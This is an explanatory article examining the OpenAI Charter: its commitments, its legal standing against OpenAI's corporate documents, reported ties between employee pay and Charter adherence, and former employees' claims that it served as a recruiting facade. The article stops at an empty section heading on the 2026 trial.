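# The OpenAI Charter in OpenAI's Internal Culture and Hiring

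## What the Charter says and whom it was written for

The OpenAI Charter is a short statement of principles that OpenAI, the artificial intelligence company behind ChatGPT, published on its website on April 9, 2018. The company started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and its founders included Sam Altman (now its chief executive), Greg Brockman (now its president) and Elon Musk. The Charter sets out the principles by which OpenAI intends to carry out its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

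This definition is economic and makes no reference to consciousness or human-like thought. It does not specify who decides when machines have met it, or on what evidence. This matters because the Charter's most unusual promise depends on how near AGI is.

OpenAI introduced the Charter as a strategy it had refined over two years, with feedback from "many people internal and external to OpenAI". Staff therefore had some input, though the company did not say how many contributed or which passages they changed. It also did not name an intended reader. The Charter is written in the first person plural ("we commit", "we will"), which suits a promise to the public and an instruction to employees about equally well. Lawmakers were an early audience. Nine days after publication, Jack Clark (2018), then on OpenAI's staff, included the Charter in his testimony to the US House of Representatives and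 said it "governs how we as an organization approach our mission". Within a year, investors and employees were signing contracts that referred to it.

### The four commitments

In the Charter's section on broadly distributed benefits, OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the good of all, and to avoid enabling uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It adds that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and that it will minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. (A fiduciary duty is a duty to put first the interests of those whose affairs one manages.) For an ordinary employee, the passage would mostly come up in decisions about customers. In 2020 OpenAI began to let selected outside developers build apps on GPT-3, its language model, and its staff reviewed every app before it went live, according to OpenAI's *Return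 of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year. A reviewer who turned down a harmful app was acting on this commitment. A manager could check such decisions one by one, as well as whether someone had disclosed a stake in a supplier. But one person's annual review could hardly show whether the work spread benefits widely, because that depends on the whole company's effect on the world over many years.

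In the long-term safety commitment, OpenAI promises to do "the research required to make AGI safe" and to get other AI developers to adopt it. Both promises can affect one person's everyday work. A researcher might have to test a model for dangerous behavior before colleagues build on it, or write up a method clearly enough for a rival laboratory to use. A manager can check whether the tests were done and whether anyone outside adopted the method, but not whether the research made AGI safer, since in 2018 there was no AGI to try it on. Good safety work also often prevents accidents that nobody then sees, so a careful employee may have little to show for it and may just look slow.

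Technical leadership is the most measurable of the four commitments. OpenAI holds that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough to influence how AGI turns out. For an engineer, this means building better models sooner, which can be tracked through benchmark scores and release dates. Even a manager who graded people on all four commitments in good faith would have the firmest evidence for this one, so the grades would probably lean toward capability work unless somebody corrected for it. The Charter presents leadership as a means of addressing AGI's impact effectively, so an employee could cite the Charter against a capability project that didn't serve that end. But it contains no method for weighing one commitment against another.

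The last commitment, cooperative orientation, is to work with other research and policy institutions and provide "public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI". In 2018 those goods included most of OpenAI's AI research, which it published. OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce its "traditional publishing" later, while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. Researchers can therefore cite the same paragraph to justify either publishing a result or withholding it, so a count of papers is of little use to a manager without a judgment about whether each should have been published.

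### The merge-and-assist clause

The Charter's safety section also commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI made this commitment because it worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a trigger.

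If OpenAI's leaders estimated that another laboratory had a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years, that would satisfy the Charter's example of a triggering condition. They would still have to decide whether the laboratory had the right values and took safety seriously, and, if so, agree with it on what assistance meant. Each step requires judgment, and the Charter doesn't say who should make these decisions.

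The clause therefore binds the company's strategy but hardly affects anyone's daily work. An engineer cannot decide for OpenAI that it will stop competing. At most, an employee could present evidence about a rival's progress or argue internally that it was time to stop. In an ordinary year, a manager would find nothing in the clause to rate employees on.

The word "merge" comes from a March 2019 announcement, not the 2018 text. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization even if its investors then received smaller payouts or none. Tech Brew, summarizing an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, reported that Dario Amodei's notes from his years at OpenAI show him advocating the clause. Amodei was a safety lead at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, a competitor.

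The same investigation describes an early test of the promise, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. While OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft in 2019, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with preserving the clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. That figure is a rival's recollection of his own anger, not a measurement. The complaint also doesn't quite match the Charter's wording, which promised that OpenAI would assist another project, something it could presumably do without merging. Still, if the account is right, a commercial contract could make the clause much less useful without any change to the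 text on the website.

### Charter, mission and legal documents

Accounts of OpenAI often confuse the Charter, the mission and the organization's founding legal documents. This began immediately. On April 10, 2018, The Next Web reported in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) that under the new charter OpenAI's mission would be to develop highly autonomous systems that outperform humans. That mistakes the definition of AGI for the mission. If OpenAI's mission were to build AGI, it would fail if somebody else built it first. In the Charter, OpenAI says it will try to build safe AGI itself, but will also consider the mission fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome".

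OpenAI has also been inconsistent in how it words its mission. It described the mission in one box of its 2020 tax return as advancing "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, and elsewhere in the return as developing AGI that benefits humanity. The first version is close to the wording that Fortune (2026) found in the filings for 2016 and 2017. Neither version quite matches the Charter, which was more than two years old by then.

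The name "Charter" can be confusing because, in American corporate law, a company's "charter" usually means its certificate of incorporation, or articles, the founding document it files with a state. OpenAI's certificate dates from December 2015, and the company attached a copy to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity regulator. Its stated purpose is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology for public benefit, and the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". AGI does not appear in it. OpenAI must have changed the wording later, because by April 2025 the articles gave its purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees who opposed the company's restructuring plans, relies on that later text.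 Because the mission is in the articles, it has a legal standing that the Charter's principles do not automatically share.

One document does keep the terms apart. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the mission is the purpose in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the "OpenAI Charter" is the published set of principles for executing it. The "PBC Delaware charter" is something else again, the certificate of the public benefit corporation that OpenAI's business became in the restructuring that year. (A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.)

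The board's powers come from the bylaws OpenAI filed in 2017, not from the Charter. Under those bylaws, the directors exercise or ultimately direct all of the nonprofit's powers. They are also its only members, so they elect and remove one another. Delaware law imposes their duties to the charitable purpose, and state attorneys general can enforce those duties. The Charter added no penalty, complaints procedure or staff vote. An employee who thought OpenAI had broken the Charter could appeal to a manager, the board or the public, but a web page on its own would probably have given them little basis for a lawsuit.

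### The capped-profit structure and its paperwork

Contracts strengthened the Charter's position in 2019. OpenAI needed far more money for computing than donors were likely to give. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), GPT-3, released in 2020, took over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. To raise the money, OpenAI created OpenAI LP in March 2019, a partnership that could take investment while the nonprofit's board kept control. OpenAI called it a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

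The partnership took over most of the staff, about 100 people at the time, and employees could now also earn capped returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at once, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. That July, Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercializing technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI would refuse to license any such technology if doing so went against the mission.

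OpenAI's March 2019 announcement described the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation" as advancing the aims of the Charter. It said that all investors and employees signed agreements putting this obligation first, even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake. The paperwork opened with a notice to that effect in a big purple box. A later version of the notice appears at the top of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). Aestas appears to have held staff equity, since the agreement includes terms on vesting and on leaving OpenAI's employment. The notice puts the duty to the mission and to "the principles advanced in the OpenAI Inc. Charter" ahead of any obligation to generate a profit, and states that the company may never make one. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, an article from a Columbia law blog, recounts that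 another OpenAI agreement went further and advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

The tax filings support part of this. In its 2020 and 2021 returns, OpenAI reported that it required the partnership agreement to give priority to "exempt purposes", the charitable purposes that earn a nonprofit its tax exemption, over maximizing profits for the other participants. OpenAI did not name the Charter in either statement, so the evidence that the Charter itself takes priority over profit comes from the 2019 announcement and the agreements.

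In a second letter, of May 2025, Not for Private Gain (2025) argued that the notice carried a good deal of legal force. On this reading, the operating agreement changed the for-profit company's duties so that the mission and the Charter came first. The nonprofit's board had the management control to hold the company to those duties, and the attorneys general could hold the board to its own. The signatories were campaigning to preserve this arrangement, so their reading calls for some caution. OpenAI's lawyers, writing to California's attorney general the same month, quoted the notice for the "duty to [the] mission" and replaced the Charter's principles with an ellipsis, perhaps only for brevity. Either way, the obligation was the company's. The notice warned employees that their equity might come second but gave them no guidance on how the Charter should shape their work.

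Accounts differ on what role the Charter played inside OpenAI. Some describe it as a working standard that managers applied to pay and reviews; the best-known source for this view is the journalist Karen Hao's 2020 profile of the company. Others see it mainly as a promise that people relied on when they agreed to join. Some critics, including former employees, call it a facade. Still others hold that OpenAI has adapted the Charter to new circumstances through its 2025 restructuring and the five principles that Altman published in April 2026.

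## The Charter as a working standard: pay, reviews and daily talk

The strongest evidence that the Charter shaped work inside OpenAI comes from an article that was otherwise critical of the company, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020). Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office for MIT Technology Review in August 2019, about sixteen months after OpenAI published the Charter and a month after Microsoft agreed to invest. Her article also draws on nearly three dozen interviews and a handful of internal documents.

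Only some of the interviewees were past or current employees. The others were collaborators, friends of the company and other experts. OpenAI's partnership had about 100 employees that spring, so even a dozen of them would have been a sizable share. Many of the current and former staff insisted on anonymity because OpenAI had not authorized them to speak or because they feared retaliation, so readers cannot tell whether a given remark came from a manager who set pay or from somebody who had left a year earlier.

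### What Hao reported about pay

Hao called the Charter "so sacred that employees' pay is tied to how well they adhere to it". Slashdot reposted the line with the rest of the profile's opening, and it also appears in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020). The line is only about pay, and isn't evidence that OpenAI graded everyone on the Charter in annual reviews or dismissed people who broke it. She also doesn't say how much pay depended on adherence.

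A company can tie pay to a set of principles in several ways, with quite different effects on employees. If OpenAI wrote the Charter into the description of a job level, it would matter mainly for promotions, as one requirement among others. If managers scored everyone's adherence at each review, the scores could affect raises every year. If OpenAI treated adherence as a minimum that nearly everyone met, it would have changed very few paychecks.

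Even a regular score might have had little effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adherence made up 30 percent of an employee's rating and technical work the other 70, both on a five-point scale. If managers gave everyone a 4 or a 5 for adherence but used the whole scale for technical work, adherence could separate two employees' ratings by at most 0.3 points, compared with 2.8 for technical work. Pay would then be tied to the Charter, as Hao reported, but technical work would still decide most of the raises.

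Later accounts of what OpenAI rewards emphasize other qualities. Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution* reported that an engineer who worked there in 2024 and 2025 recalled OpenAI promoting people who had good ideas and could carry them out. The engineer said that presenting well at all-hands meetings and political maneuvering mattered less than at rival companies. This is one person's impression from at least four years after Hao's profile, when the company was far larger, so it can't refute what she found. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's job postings emphasized demonstrated ability, technical depth and "mission alignment". Mission alignment comes closest to Hao's finding, but someone can share the mission of making AGI benefit everybody while disagreeing with the Charter about how to achieve it.

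### Brockman's recitations and other daily talk

Hao wrote that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, recited the Charter "like scripture". The Next Web repeated the comparison, writing that the document had taken on an "almost biblical quality". Both descriptions rest on Hao's judgment. If Brockman was speaking for her benefit, he had good reason to keep to the official text, as most executives do with a visiting reporter. The recitation is decent evidence that he knew the Charter well and wanted people to associate it with OpenAI, but weaker evidence that he and his colleagues used it to settle arguments.

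Some of the office talk was about the Charter's subject but not necessarily its text. Employees voted every year on when they thought AGI would arrive, and half the lab bet that it was likely to happen within 15 years. Hao reported that people mostly saw the vote as a fun way to bond. The question was relevant to the Charter's merge-and-assist clause, which depends on this sort of forecast. But the clause also requires a view on who will build AGI, and its example of a trigger covers only the next two years.

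OpenAI's *Interview guide* lists the Charter as recommended general reading for applicants, along with research publications and blog posts. In engineering interviews, according to the guide, OpenAI generally looks for well-designed solutions, high-quality code, optimal performance and good test coverage. It also evaluates candidates on communication and collaboration. An interviewer might well have noticed that a candidate had read the Charter, but recommending it to applicants is not the same as using it as a hiring standard.

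### What "adherence" could reward

Adhering to a document can mean knowing its contents, agreeing with it, or making decisions that follow it. Hao's sentence is consistent with any of these, and an employee could do well on one and badly on another.

Knowledge is the easiest to check. A manager could ask an engineer to explain the merge-and-assist clause and mark the answer. This would have some value, since an employee who has never heard of the clause can't point out that it might apply. But employees can know the words and still understand them differently. In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, Hao recalled a joke from the company's early days that every employee would give you a different answer if you asked what AGI was and what OpenAI was trying to do. She added that AGI "is not actually defined", but the Charter does define it, by reference to economically valuable work. If the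 joke had some truth in it, either employees weren't using that definition or it was too loose to settle their disagreements.

Agreement is harder to observe, and linking it to pay makes it harder still, because people who could lose money have a reason to hide their doubts. Agreement may also have been a poor way to distinguish between employees. *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, a post written when OpenAI had nearly 300 employees, gives its author's impressions, not based on a survey, of why they joined. Only a minority would have named reducing existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe) as their top reason, but significantly more would have named reducing risk of some kind, or other principles in the Charter. If that impression was right, many employees already agreed with much of the Charter when they joined, and a bonus for agreement would mostly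 have rewarded people for views they already held.

They might not have agreed with one another, either. Hao later said that each person at OpenAI sees the mission and how to achieve it through a "personal value system" (quoted in PPC Land's *OpenAI functions as modern empire not company says investigative journalist*). Two employees could both sincerely support broadly distributed benefits, with one meaning cheap access to a product and the other a public say in how the technology is used.

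The decisions people make matter most to outsiders and are the hardest to grade. In 2019, for example, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but at first withheld the full version, citing the danger of misuse. Hao told Big Think that she eventually came to see this as the first clash between two camps inside OpenAI, the "doomers" and the "boomers". The doomers feared that AI could kill everyone and wanted to advance quickly but release nothing, to buy time to make the model safer. The boomers expected AI to bring enormous benefits and were upset at being criticized for withholding a technology when they saw no need to.

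Both camps could have cited the Charter, since its paragraph on publishing can justify either withholding a model or sharing it. A manager grading one employee from each camp on adherence to the Charter could have given both full marks, but then the grades would not have distinguished between them. If the manager had taken a side, the grades would have measured agreement with the manager.

The same difficulty arises when an employee objects to a project. Someone who quotes the Charter to argue that a planned product would concentrate power is adhering to it about as closely as anyone could, but a manager who takes adherence to mean enthusiasm for the company's plans might see that person as a problem. The Charter doesn't name anyone to interpret it, so the job would usually have fallen to the managers whose projects employees might object to.

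According to Hao, OpenAI's leaders cared a good deal about agreement. She told Big Think that Altman often tells employees OpenAI is an unusual company. She thinks he is referring partly to the degree of alignment he seeks among staff through a "quasi-religious sense of purpose". But a shared sense of purpose is only loosely connected to a written standard, which employees can also use to judge their leaders.

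### The "misalignment" and how readers took it

Hao's main finding was a "misalignment" between what OpenAI said in public and how it worked in private. She concluded that competitiveness and the pressure to raise money had worn away its founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration. Employees' accounts suggested a company "obsessed with maintaining secrecy, protecting its image, and retaining the loyalty of its employees". *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary of the profile from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI kept certain projects secret, made employees sign non-disclosure agreements and forbade them to talk to the press.

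This and the finding about pay could both be true, though they seem to clash. Hao measured OpenAI against ideals that date largely from its founding in 2015, when it committed to sharing its research, code and patents. The 2018 Charter had already moved away from some of those ideals. It warned that OpenAI would publish less, and it called for technical leadership, which in practice means competing with other laboratories. An engineer who kept quiet about a new model and worked late to beat DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, could have scored well for adherence to the Charter while contributing to what Hao criticized.

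Other parts of her criticism do count against the Charter's influence. In the Charter, OpenAI commits to cooperate with other institutions and expresses concern about a competitive race, so a loss of collaboration departs from the text. Guarding the company's image has no basis in the Charter. The concern with loyalty also suggests that OpenAI may have tied pay to the Charter to help keep employees in line. Hao's reporting makes that plausible but does not establish it, and former employees who later called the Charter a facade were making a broader accusation.

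Readers disagreed about whether the profile's tone was justified. Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism* called it "illuminating" and said it showed a company struggling with profitability, transparency and diversity. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board, called for more transparency and for regulation. DeepLearning.AI was milder, saying it would be happy to see OpenAI's employees and investors do well but also wanted AI organizations to share their research and keep hype to a minimum.

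The complaint that the profile's tone was harsher than its evidence justified came up on a forum for effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and takes a strong interest in AI risk. The thread, *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, opened with a post endorsing the view of Rao Kambhampati, a former president of the main American association for AI research. Although he had criticized OpenAI himself in the past, he thought the profile read like a hit piece "without an actual hit". One commenter advised people not to trust Hao in future, while another suggested that an editor might have made the headline and tone harsher.

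Others in the thread defended the article's substance. One agreed that it made more accusations than it supported, but found its two main criticisms reasonable. This commenter said that a company called OpenAI should expect people to want openness, even if the Charter had since qualified it, and that many of its press releases read like hype, citing the announcement of Microsoft's investment as one that all but promised AGI. Someone else replied that people made the same complaint about DeepMind, IBM and the field in general. Another participant found parts of the culture "deeply worrying", though possibly exaggerated, because people who become very emotionally invested in their work tend to burn out.

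Kambhampati's objection somewhat weakens the profile's general picture, which depends heavily on impressions and anonymous accounts. It does less to weaken the sentence about pay, which makes a specific claim that OpenAI could have denied. Nobody in the thread disputed that claim, but this is weak evidence that it is true, since most of the commenters probably had no way of knowing how OpenAI set salaries.

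### Altman's email and Hao's later view

Altman responded to the profile in an email to staff, which Hao later made public in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). He called the criticism of a gap between perception and reality fair and wanted to address it through public messaging. He also defended OpenAI's ability to adapt as it learned more. He considered the leak of internal documents the most serious issue.

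The email is useful evidence because Altman wrote it at the time, for employees who could compare it with what they saw at work. But he conceded only in general terms that outsiders misperceived OpenAI, which doesn't confirm any particular finding of Hao's. His complaint about the leak does imply that the documents were genuine. It also shows how differently people could apply the Charter. An employee who believed that OpenAI was misleading the public might have justified the leak by citing the company's "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. Altman considered the leak the worst part of the affair, and a manager who agreed with him would be unlikely to have rewarded the leaker for adhering to the Charter.

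The Charter supports the defense of adaptability, since it said OpenAI expected its publishing to change. But if a company's leaders can change both its practices and their reading of its principles, an employee's adherence to those principles depends partly on keeping up with the changes. Altman proposed to fix the gap through messaging, which left it unclear whether he thought OpenAI needed to change any of its practices.

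Hao became more critical of OpenAI over the next five years. Her book *Empire of AI* is based on interviews with more than 260 people employed by or close to the company, according to Big Think. She told Big Think that she had first believed OpenAI meant well and later took a wrong turn. She now thought its founders had wanted from the start to replace Google as the dominant force in AI, and had found a good story to justify this. She said OpenAI had not responded to the book.

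That judgment is much harsher than the one in her profile, and it concerns the founders' motives, which are difficult to establish from interviews. It doesn't contradict what she reported about pay, since a company can adopt a principle for its image and still apply it to its staff. Hao also described people who sincerely held their beliefs about AI, some of whom spoke to her in voices trembling with anxiety. She reported that the beliefs of employees she had followed for years had shifted dramatically since they joined, surrounded by colleagues who talked in religious undertones every day. If she is right about that, conversation at work may have shaped employees' beliefs more than any pay formula did.

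## The Charter as a promise to recruits, and the charge that it was a facade

Some former OpenAI employees say that the Charter was part of why they took the job. In April 2025, twelve of them argued along these lines in an amicus brief, which people who are not parties to a lawsuit file to help the court. One of the twelve, the researcher Todor Markov, went further in his own declaration and called the Charter a "smoke screen". He was accusing OpenAI of making a promise it did not mean, which is different from breaking a promise it had meant, though news coverage tends to treat the two documents as one accusation.

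### What the twelve said about joining

Elon Musk had sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the company's charitable purpose. By then he ran a competitor, xAI. That December, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have kept a shareholding but given up operational control, and Musk wanted the court to stop the change. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, filed the brief for the former employees, who had worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024.

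The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that the mission, as the Charter set it out, was central to the signatories' decision to join, according to their own account. They also said OpenAI had used its nonprofit governance to recruit people, particularly those worried about AI safety. Some recruits reportedly turned down Google or Anthropic because they believed nonprofit oversight would keep OpenAI ethical. Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* reports that the signatories recalled executives repeatedly stressing how important the structure was to the mission.

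The rejected offers from Anthropic are especially informative because former OpenAI staff founded that company and it also emphasizes safety. A recruit could find concern about AI risk at either company, but Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and only OpenAI had a controlling nonprofit. For those who turned Anthropic down, nonprofit control may have mattered more than anything in the Charter's text.

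Altman made the same case to existing employees. According to the brief, as reported in Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025), he told an all-hands meeting in late 2020 that the nonprofit's governance was "critical" to putting safety and broad benefits ahead of short-term financial gains. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other colleagues left that year to found Anthropic, so Altman had good reason to reassure those who remained.

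It is hard to tell from the coverage how much the Charter itself attracted recruits. *Ex-OpenAI staff oppose startup overhaul in Musk legal fight*, a Bloomberg report by Ghaffary and Nayak, attributes the line that OpenAI "is not organized for the private gain of any person" to the 2018 Charter, but it comes from the 2015 certificate of incorporation. Recruits may have confused the two documents too, and someone who joined "because of the Charter" may have been thinking of the mission, or just the fact that a charity was in charge.

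The signatories' main argument about the Charter was that, without nonprofit control, OpenAI could "no longer credibly commit" to the merge-and-assist clause. Helping a rival finish first would cost OpenAI's shareholders a great deal of money. A nonprofit board with no shareholders of its own could accept that loss, but a company controlled by shareholders would be under pressure to "race ahead to catch up", perhaps by cutting corners on safety. This argument about incentives is sound even if everyone at OpenAI was sincere.

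Twelve people cannot speak for the whole workforce. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reported that most of them had worked in AI safety, alignment research or policy, where the Charter's promises would matter most. Several were already public critics. Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI and did not sign the brief, expressed similar disappointment, writing that the restructuring was "not what I signed up for". But when the nonprofit's board used its power to fire Altman in November 2023, employees revolted on his behalf and he was back within days. Many of them stood to make money from a planned sale of shares, and they may not have seen the firing as a defense of the Charter. Even so, nonprofit control was evidently not the top priority for most of them that week.

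### Markov's reasoning

Markov reached his view of the Charter indirectly, by way of the agreements that OpenAI asked people to sign when they left. Put in order, his reasoning as Goldman and The Decoder report it runs like this:

1. OpenAI made departing employees sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements (promises not to criticize the company) if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned.
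2. Altman denied knowing about this, but documents bearing his signature later surfaced.
3. Altman had therefore lied to employees and was "a person of low integrity".
4. He was probably also lying to them about other important things, including OpenAI's commitment to the Charter.
5. The Charter had therefore helped OpenAI to "attract and retain idealistic talent" but had put "no real check" on how fast the company expanded or pushed toward AGI.

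The restructuring plan then further convinced him that the Charter and the mission had always been "a facade to manipulate its workforce and the public."

The claim about the agreements is well supported. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Kelsey Piper of Vox, who had seen the exit agreement and said it barred people from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Jacob Hilton, another of the twelve, wrote in May 2024 that he had signed only to avoid losing his vested equity. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who also signed the brief, said he had given up his equity to avoid being bound by the agreement. Hasnain reproduces on a personal site a passage of Vox's reporting about a separation letter that gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release or lose their units. The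 same passage quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, acknowledging to staff that the provision dated from 2019.

OpenAI replied that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if a departing employee refused to sign, according to IT Brew (2024). So the equity was probably safer than people feared. But an employee with 60 days to decide could not know that, and the threat could therefore work without OpenAI carrying it out. OpenAI later promised to leave vested equity alone and to release former employees from the agreements.

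Whether Altman lied is less certain. He wrote on May 18, 2024, that the provision should never have been in any document, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox then published papers showing that on April 10, 2023, he had signed the incorporation documents of the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. Business Insider quotes Piper as saying that several passages in them gave the company near-arbitrary powers. The holding company may have been Aestas, whose own agreement put the Charter's principles ahead of profit. Altman's signature proves that he had the chance to read those passages, but not that he did, since chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have prepared. Markov could be right, but carelessness would also explain these facts.

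Later testimony gives some independent support to his low opinion of Altman's honesty. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who now runs her own AI company, testified in 2026 that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes her as saying that he told different people opposite things. Altman rejected this description of him under oath and said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Fortune, 2026).

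The argument is weakest where it moves from Altman's character to the Charter. People who lie to escape embarrassment may still be sincere about their other stated beliefs. The Charter was also not Altman's alone. OpenAI wrote it with feedback from many people, and Amodei, who became one of Altman's harshest critics, had pushed for its most demanding clause. The Charter could hardly have been a facade "all along" if some of the people who shaped it were fighting to make OpenAI follow it. A restructuring plan from 2024 also reveals little about what anyone intended in 2018.

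A narrower version of the charge is easier to defend. OpenAI's leaders may have been sincere about the Charter when the company published it, but may have kept using it to recruit after they stopped letting it constrain them. Markov's statement that the Charter "had been used" as a smoke screen is consistent with this version, but the words "all along" are not.

He could also have made a more direct argument from the exit agreements. In the Charter, OpenAI says its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. Former employees are among the few people who could warn the public if the company neglected safety, and OpenAI had given them a financial reason to keep quiet for life. That practice is hard to reconcile with the Charter whether or not Altman knew of it. It also means that, before May 2024, silence from former employees was poor evidence that they thought OpenAI was keeping its word.

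Markov signed both documents, which are in slight tension. If the Charter never restrained OpenAI, its commitments had little credibility to lose in a restructuring. The two positions are compatible if the leaders' good faith was not enough and the nonprofit's legal control was worth keeping for that reason, as Markov seems to think. "The nonprofit needs to retain control of the for-profit," he wrote on X, adding that the filing had nothing to do with Musk.

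### Interests, OpenAI's reply and the court's refusal

Markov was a researcher at Anthropic when he made the declaration, which is a reason for caution. But he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. He is therefore unlikely to have made the accusation for money, though this doesn't strengthen his inference about the Charter.

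OpenAI did not comment directly on what he had said about Altman. It said in a statement that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. It added that a public benefit corporation was the structure used by xAI and by Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The remark about Anthropic is a fair point to some extent, since people who work there presumably find that structure acceptable, but it doesn't apply to those who had turned Anthropic down because OpenAI offered something else. The signatories' complaint was about who would control the business, which an unchanged mission does not settle.

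OpenAI's fuller argument was that it needed investors to pay for the mission and that the nonprofit's stake would grow more valuable as the business did. It was also under time pressure. Reuters reported that a $40 billion funding round depended on completing the change by the end of 2025. (OpenAI revised the plan before completing it that October.)

In an order on motions to dismiss, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to accept the brief, writing that it "contains factual assertions and does not assist the Court's understanding" of the legal issues. At that stage a court normally assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so accounts of why employees had joined were of no use to her. She did not find that the accounts were false. She had earlier accepted an amicus brief from Encode, a youth-led AI safety group, when she was deciding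 whether to halt the restructuring temporarily.

### The New Yorker investigation

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker, based partly on memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and more than 200 pages of Amodei's notes. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". They also wrote that neither collection contained a single piece of conclusive proof.

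Amodei's account of Microsoft's power to block mergers under the 2019 deal is the part most relevant to the Charter. In the passage Zvi quotes, Amodei got another colleague to confirm the provision to Altman, who says he doesn't remember this. If Amodei's account is accurate, it supports Markov's phrase "no real check" better than anything in the declaration. It also weakens the twelve's argument that nonprofit control made the merge-and-assist clause credible, because the nonprofit was in control in 2019 and OpenAI still signed away part of its freedom to act on the clause.

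Farrow and Marantz also report that Altman told early recruits OpenAI would remain a pure nonprofit, and that programmers took significant pay cuts to work there. The earliest of these recruits joined before the Charter existed, so they relied on the mission and the nonprofit form. The capped-profit company created in 2019 departed from what they had been told.

A later episode is closer to the charge that OpenAI used its principles to keep people. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date to a new "superalignment" team, which was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, told The New Yorker that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". Four people who worked on or closely with the team put its share at between one and two percent, and OpenAI dissolved the team the following year. OpenAI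 disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work. In response to the article, an employee who posts as roon said that alignment remained one of OpenAI's largest research programs and among the best supplied with computing power. The pledge was separate from the Charter, but it matches the pattern Markov described. It was a safety commitment that helped keep worried researchers, and the company then failed to honor it.

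Idealistic employees could also get in the leadership's way. While Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director, executives discussed a plan known internally as the "countries plan". Clark described Brockman's aim as a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would need to fund OpenAI because holding back would be dangerous. Brockman says he wasn't serious. Several employees talked about quitting, and the company dropped the plan. Page Hedley, then an OpenAI employee, said that Altman always gave more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers. So even if leaders valued the company's principles mainly for recruiting, recruits could hold them to those principles for as long as OpenAI needed their work.

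### What witnesses said at the 2026 trial

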